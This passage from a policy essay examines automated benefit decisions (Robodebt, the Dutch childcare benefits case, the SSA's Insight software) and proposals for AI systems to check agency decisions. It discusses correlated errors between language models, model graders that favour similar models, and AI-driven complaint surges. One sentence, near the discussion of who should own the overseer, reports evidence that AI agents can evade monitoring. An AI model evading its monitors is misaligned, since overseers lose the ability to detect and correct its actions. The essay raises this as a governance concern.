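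*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, points out that the government's current mandatory policy covers only AI, so it misses most automated decisions, including those made by Robodebt and the aged care tool, which followed fixed rules. The AI Act has a similar gap. Chaney also wants external reviewers to be able to remake a high-risk decision by hand. Under the plans for disability support, she writes, the tribunal could only send a person back for a new assessment, and the answers would go into the same tool.

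The bill's first and second readings were moved on the same day, and Parliament has not voted on it. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support, so its main effect may be to show the Attorney-General what a finished framework could look like.

### Cost, delay and box-ticking

Every check costs money that an agency could spend on benefits. Chaney concedes that review rights could burden the government if many people request reviews, and suggests that low-risk uses may not need them. Canada likewise requires little for systems at level 1. For systems that can take away someone's income, checking makes financial sense. Compensation for Robodebt comes to as much as A$660 million, on top of the refunds. If a thorough review cost A$1 million per system, reviews would pay for themselves by preventing one such failure in 660 systems. This assumes that officials act on what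 the reviewers find, but they did not act on the legal advice of 2014.

Delay can hurt claimants too. If a new tool would shorten the wait for 5,000 people a month by two weeks, a three-month review makes 15,000 people wait two weeks longer. Until the tests are complete, an agency can reduce this harm by letting the software approve clear cases immediately while staff handle possible refusals. That is fair only if the agency bears the loss from wrong approvals. The Dutch parents received their advances promptly but were ruined when the tax authority reclaimed them.

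Box-ticking is the hardest of the three problems to solve. Officials who want a system to go live fill in the form used to decide whether it can, and a completed form can make a bad system look safe, much as a token human reviewer can. Publication and outside experts make careless answers riskier, and the Canadian lawyer's use of the assessments suggests that the forms contain useful information. However, a peer reviewer in Canada can only criticise, and the body that the Royal Commission proposed would monitor and audit but might not be able to stop a system. At level 4, a Canadian department does need outside approval, from the Treasury Board. That approval is no guarantee of safety, because the Board is a committee of ministers, and ministers approved Robodebt in Australia.

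## Proposals for AI systems to oversee agency decisions

An auditor who carefully checks 1,000 decisions out of a million will probably miss an error that affects only 100 people. Software could read all one million, so some researchers want AI systems to help oversee other automated systems. In a public agency, these systems could check every decision before it goes out, audit past decisions, answer first-stage appeals, or help the people affected find errors and write challenges.

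The general idea is about ten years old. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) called for "AI Guardians", programs that would keep other AI systems within the law. They argued that software that keeps learning after launch can drift from its programmers' guidelines, and that no human could follow such changes in real time. In *Keeping AI Legal*, they add that auditors and inspectors need their own AI programs to make sure such systems obey the law.

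Some of the proposed AI guardians would investigate after something has gone wrong, while others would monitor a system as it runs. A guardian doesn't have to be cleverer than the system it oversees. The proposal compares it to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than a house's wiring but reliably cuts the power.

The examples in these proposals are mostly drones, self-driving cars and hospitals, and the argument that AI must oversee systems that learn fits the welfare cases poorly. Robodebt's formula never changed, and Australia's job-seeker software became unlawful because the law changed but the software didn't. Scale is a better argument for AI oversight of benefits offices, since no agency has enough staff to recheck a million decisions.

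### Checking decisions before they go out

A check before issue could run like this:

1. The agency's software or an official produces a draft decision.
2. A separate AI system reads the draft, the evidence and the law, and works out its own answer.
3. If the two answers agree, the agency issues the decision.
4. If they differ, an official opens the file, decides, and records why.

The US Social Security Administration has used a simpler version for years. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) describes Insight, a program that staff in the agency's appeals office built to find likely errors in judges' decisions on disability benefits. It flags places where the text of a decision seems to contradict itself or depart from agency policy.

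Staff who write decisions for the judges run Insight on their drafts. According to ACT-IAC's *Insight*, the alerts let them fix problems before a case moves to another employee or to the claimant. Analysts in the appeals office also run Insight on decisions judges have already issued, usually because a claimant has appealed.

The appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use Insight. Those who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and finished 4.7 days sooner. Senior staff sent back 12.6% of the Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the other analysts' cases. These are good results, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the more careful ones may have been more eager to try it.

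A second study of two kinds of flag found that more than 86% were accurate. This doesn't show how many errors Insight missed. If 86 of 100 flags were right, the decisions might have contained 90 errors or 900. One employee told the inspector general about legal errors in a decision that Insight had not flagged.

The inspector general could not tell whether Insight had improved the drafts, because the agency had not tracked whether the appeals office was sending fewer cases back to the judges. Of 274 users who answered a survey, 219 found the flags accurate. The agency's own policy office had never checked whether the flags matched its policy on disability. Australia's employment department left a similar gap when it tested its job-seeker software.

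An agency that runs its own checking software can choose which mistakes it looks for. The agency using Insight first made it compulsory for decisions fully in the claimant's favour, and planned to add refusals later. Staff had previously reviewed only 1.6% of favourable decisions before payment, so the software greatly extended the checks on these decisions. People who had wrongly lost benefited less, unless they appealed and the analyst chose to use the program.

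Insight's reported results date from before chatbots were in wide use. A current language model could probably compare a decision with both the medical evidence and the agency's policy, though the agency would have to test that separately.

### Auditing past decisions and answering first appeals

An outside body could run a similar system over decisions an agency has already made. The system would decide each case again, and auditors would group the disagreements by cause. If it disagreed with 18,000 decisions and 14,000 of those depended on the same income rule, a lawyer could settle most of the disagreements by answering one question about that rule.

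Such an audit could have shown that hundreds of thousands of Robodebt files contained no evidence of income in any particular fortnight, a pattern no single recipient could have seen. It would not have shown what each recipient really owed, since the department often had only yearly tax figures.

AI could also give the first answer to an appeal. If a claimant objected and sent in a payslip, for example, the system would review her file with the new evidence. In Britain, it could take over much of mandatory reconsideration, the stage at which the Department for Work and Pensions reviews its own decision. This would speed up appeals. Thousands of Dutch parents' objections to redress decisions were still open at the end of 2025, and some probably depended on a document that software could have read in seconds.

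The safest design would let the system grant appeals but leave every refusal to a person. Suppose 3,000 people appeal, and the system correctly grants 1,000 clear cases on the first day. Staff then have 2,000 left and more time for each. The agency would have to accept some wrong grants and would need a rule against reclaiming the money years later. If the system could also refuse appeals, many claimants would give up after a refusal, and its mistakes would look like cases where nobody had a complaint.

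### Helping people find errors and write challenges

AI can also work for the claimant. A chatbot given her decision letter and payslips can explain the rule, repeat the calculation and draft an objection. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists other ways AI can make dealing with an office easier, such as keeping track of deadlines, collecting documents and sparing people from explaining their case again to each new official.

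In the earlier example, an agency makes 20,000 wrong decisions, half the people affected notice, a fifth of those appeal, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see, so 1,200 are corrected. If chatbots raised the share who notice to 60% and the share who appeal to 40%, reviewers would correct 2,880, which would still leave more than 17,000 people with a wrong decision. If the extra work left reviewers so rushed that they corrected only 40% of the errors they saw, the number corrected would fall to 1,920.

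A chatbot's advice is also limited by current law and by which rulings are published. A Dutch parent who had asked one in 2015 whether to appeal would have received an accurate but discouraging answer, because the Council of State was rejecting arguments like hers. An Australian who asked about averaging in 2018 might have learned little about the rulings in favour of other recipients, because the tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions.

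Unlike the other two forms of AI oversight, this one is already widely used and needed no approval. Officials at several courts and complaints bodies believe it is adding to their work. The table draws on Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), a report on the courts that hear benefit disputes in the German state of Hesse, and on figures from the European Ombudsman (2026), Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, and Guy and Tomlinson's *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (2026).

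| Body | New cases in 2024 | New cases in 2025 | What officials think about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social courts in Hesse | 17,067 | 20,330 | It makes filings much longer |
| European Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 | AI tools probably suggest the office to people |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 | 2,725 | The rise is linked to AI tools |
| Judicial review in England and Wales | 2,953 | 3,647 | The judge in charge suspects that people without lawyers are using AI |

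The growth has continued in 2026. Hesse's social courts received 6,138 cases in the first quarter, 46% more than a year earlier. In England and Wales, people made 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of the year. At that pace the total for 2026 would be 5,260, or 44% more than in 2025. Guy and Tomlinson give the increase as 36%, which doesn't match their own counts.

Schmitz and colleagues looked for such surges in 12 countries and found 84 cases in 11 of them. Nine of the cases concerned benefits and social protection. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text and did the rest by hand. Some filings in German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

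### How much of the increase is due to AI

Nobody has measured AI's share of these increases. Schmitz and colleagues say their method can't establish cause, and some of the increases they found began before ChatGPT existed. *Generative complaints*, by a British writer who obtained monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies, reports that none of them seems to have formally analysed AI's role.

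Other causes are easy to find. The president of Hesse's higher social court, Wilhelm Wolf, thinks the increase is unsurprising when living costs are rising and more people need benefits. Cases about the basic benefit for jobseekers rose by 42% in 2025. The courts had also been unusually quiet beforehand, and received far more cases in 2018 (27,879) than in 2025. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 33% more complaints in 2025-26 and used the increase to argue for better local services, according to LGSCO's *What are people complaining about?*

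Still, officials in many countries, handling different kinds of cases, have independently reached the same conclusion, often from the wording of the letters. AI seems very likely to be making complaints longer and at least somewhat more frequent.

It is less clear whether the extra complaints have merit. The European Ombudsman received 54% more complaints but opened only 19% more inquiries, so the share of complaints that led to an inquiry fell from about 18% to 14%. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, rejected most of its complaints as inadmissible. Many of the complainants had probably gone to the wrong office on a chatbot's advice.

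British figures, by contrast, suggest that the increase in complaints is not mostly junk. PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), a briefing by the ombudsman for health and central government, shows that caseloads at six ombudsman schemes rose by between 16% and 42% in two years. The four schemes that gave figures still upheld between 71% and 86% of complaints in 2024-25, though these rates probably leave out complaints that staff turned away early.

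More cases don't always lead to longer waits either. In *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the president of Sozialgericht Duisburg, another German social court, attributes a jump in urgent cases largely to claimants' use of AI. The average case there still took less time in 2025 than the year before, falling from 14.8 months to 13.65.

### How agencies and courts respond

Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 17% of all cases, they made it harder to make a submission. For example, Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. In 25%, governments introduced AI tools of their own, and in 15% they made small changes to the service. The Dutch stopped firms from collecting fees for some of the objections they file against property valuations.

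The ICO, Britain's information regulator, has published advice on AI-written freedom of information requests, some of which misquote the law (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026). Some British bodies now set word limits or require people to use a template, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *The Guardian*. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. The European Ombudsman has hired an AI officer and set up a task force, partly to reduce complaints about matters outside its remit (Brussels Signal, *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge*, 2026).

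Nearly all the official AI tools in the cases Schmitz and colleagues found do one small job, such as sorting public comments or spotting fake medical certificates. They help offices handle what people send in but don't check whether the offices' own decisions were right, although the same technology could do both.

In Hesse, Wolf wants the courts to use more AI and to reconsider whether benefit cases should remain free of court fees. A fee would reduce the number of cases, but whether it deterred people would depend much more on how poor they are than on how strong their case is. NRV (2026), an association of German judges, accepts that AI-written filings could make claimants wait longer, because courts have to examine them carefully. It suggests simple online access to the social courts, with help for those who need it.

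Templates are better than fees for appeals about ordinary mistakes. A form on which claimants identify the wrong figure could replace a 200-page letter with one line and a payslip. But the form would have no place to argue that the rule itself is unlawful, and a strict word limit might cut off the only argument that could help other people. An agency that uses templates should keep a separate route for such challenges.

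### What wider coverage would add

AI that checks decisions can find errors that no one has noticed or complained about, which is its main advantage over AI that helps claimants. In the example with 20,000 wrong decisions, appeals correct 1,200. A system that read all one million decisions and caught 90% of the errors would find 18,000. It would also find about 90 of the 100 people affected by a rare fault that an auditor with a sample of 1,000 would probably miss.

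If the system wrongly flagged 5% of the 980,000 correct decisions, officials would receive 49,000 false alarms along with the 18,000 real errors, so nearly three quarters of the flags would be wrong. Reviewing all 67,000 flags at 15 minutes each would take about 16,750 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff, which is a small expense for an agency of this size. The greater danger is that officials who see mostly false alarms will start to dismiss every flag.

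Wider coverage wouldn't always help the person concerned, because a checker would also find overpayments, which people seldom appeal. This is a good reason to check before the decision goes out, when the agency can correct the amount without creating a debt. If an audit found the same error two years later, the agency would demand money that the family had already spent, which is how Dutch parents got into trouble.

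An AI system that checks decisions also can't find facts that are missing from the agency's file. If the city with the rent grant model has the wrong income for a tenant, a second system that reads the same record will repeat the error. British claimants miss out on billions of pounds because the Department for Work and Pensions lacks information about them, and rereading its files would recover little of that money.

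### When the checker makes the same mistake

The figure of 18,000 depends on the checker's mistakes being independent of the agency's. If they are, a checker that catches 90% of 20,000 errors catches 18,000 and leaves 2,000. But if a mistaken rule caused 15,000 of the errors and the checker applies the same rule, it passes all 15,000. It catches 90% of the other 5,000, which leaves 500, so 15,500 people still have a wrong decision.

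Adding more checkers that share the mistaken rule hardly helps, since a second one would reduce the remaining errors only from 15,500 to 15,050. If the checkers were independent, a second one would reduce the remaining errors from 2,000 to 200.

An AI checker can repeat an agency's mistake if it follows the agency's instructions. A checker using the Australian welfare department's manual would have passed every Robodebt demand, as would a human tester using the same manual. The remedy is for someone outside the agency to write the checker's instructions from the statute. Testers can also plant files with known errors, such as a debt for someone who owes nothing, and count how many the checker finds.

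The problem can also come from the models themselves, and this is harder to fix. Agencies that start to draft decisions with language models may well use another language model to check the drafts. Companies train these models on similar text with similar methods, and several studies have tested whether they make mistakes on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

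When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it gave models weaker than itself higher marks than they deserved, especially those from its own company. This happens because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right. They also cite Goel and co-authors, who found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. An agency that buys its drafting tool and its checker from one supplier should therefore expect the checker to rate the drafts too highly.

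The same paper simulated how this affects job applicants. Up to 20 employers each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the 20 rankings had been independent. A claimant whose case goes through an AI-drafted decision, an AI check and an AI-run first appeal may likewise have fewer real chances than it seems.

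Newer models have not removed the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two chatbot answers was better. They express the loss of independence as the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Five smaller models, each run with two styles of prompt, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

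These three models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. If two models each got 8 cases in 100 wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in fewer than one case, and the second would catch more than seven of the first one's eight mistakes. At 7.7 times the chance rate, both would be wrong in about five cases, and the second would catch about three.

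Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent but didn't always make the majority vote more accurate. On one set of questions, the mixed group did best of the groups tested. On the other, the three leading models were right 93.3% of the time and the mixed group 91.5%. An agency therefore can't choose its checkers by their independence alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing them on a small set of cases with trusted answers.

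Using a different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two programs built specially for grading and found that the two types tended to make the same errors. The study couldn't establish why. One possible reason is that the human graders disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may not have been errors.

None of these experiments involved benefit decisions, and choosing the better chatbot answer differs from applying a statute to a payslip. Most benefit calculations still come from fixed rules, and a language model is unlikely to repeat a programmer's error just because of how it was trained. The findings matter most where language models both make and check the decisions.

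People share errors too. Dutch district judges followed the Council of State's strict reading for years, and officials trained from one manual will misread the law in the same way. A fair comparison would measure whether an AI checker repeats more of an agency's mistakes than the agency's own reviewers do. Nobody seems to have tested this for benefit decisions. Until someone does, it would be sensible for agencies to have people decide a small random sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing either system's answer.

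### Who authorises the overseer and who answers for it

Even an accurate AI checker needs authority to act. An agency that runs one on its own draft decisions is managing its staff, and probably needs no more permission than it does for random file checks. But Parliament gave the power to decide appeals to particular officials or tribunals, and a general power to use computers does not clearly let an agency delegate it to software. German law would already rule out full automation wherever the decision involves discretion.

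Somebody also has to answer for the overseer's mistakes. Etzioni and Etzioni want the people who build and use both kinds of system to have the final say over them, including the power to switch them off, because those people are responsible for them. That may be reasonable for a car maker, but in a benefits office it would leave the agency in charge of its own overseer. An agency under pressure to save money could set the overseer to look only for overpayments, as the Robodebt scheme did, or switch it off when it found too many errors. An ombudsman or audit office that reports to parliament would be a better owner.

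There is also evidence that AI agents can evade monitoring, which makes it harder to meet Etzioni and Etzioni's condition that a system must not outwit the guardian that oversees it.

The overseer's findings can also harm people. If it flags a correct award as a mistake, the claimant may wait weeks for her money without learning why, much like someone flagged by DWP's Advances model. If it approves a wrong refusal, the agency may tell her that two systems agreed, although the second may have added almost no evidence. She would need to know that the overseer had checked her case and what it had found, and the tribunal would have to be free to ignore that finding.

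Supporters of AI oversight can reply that most of these objections apply only to systems that make decisions. If AI only detects possible errors, while officials decide what to do about them and courts settle what the law means, then officials and courts keep their authority and the AI needs no mandate from voters. Aziz Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated system also becomes more practical if someone continually measures how well the system performs.

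This reply is largely convincing for a checker that adds to existing reviews. It is weaker if the agency cuts those reviews because it has a checker, since decisions the checker doesn't flag would then get no human attention. Whoever set the threshold for a flag would in effect decide which claimants get a second look. The agency could limit the harm by publishing the threshold and having staff review some unflagged cases every month.

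The reply also assumes that agencies fail mainly because they don't detect their errors. That was true of the job-seeker cancellations, where a system that compared the software with the amended law might have reported the error in April 2022 and prevented most of the 985 unlawful decisions. In Robodebt, however, government lawyers had identified the flaw before the scheme began, and tribunal members identified it again hundreds of times. Officials left those warnings unanswered, and they could have done the same with a warning from an AI system unless a law had required them to suspend the debts or defend them in court.
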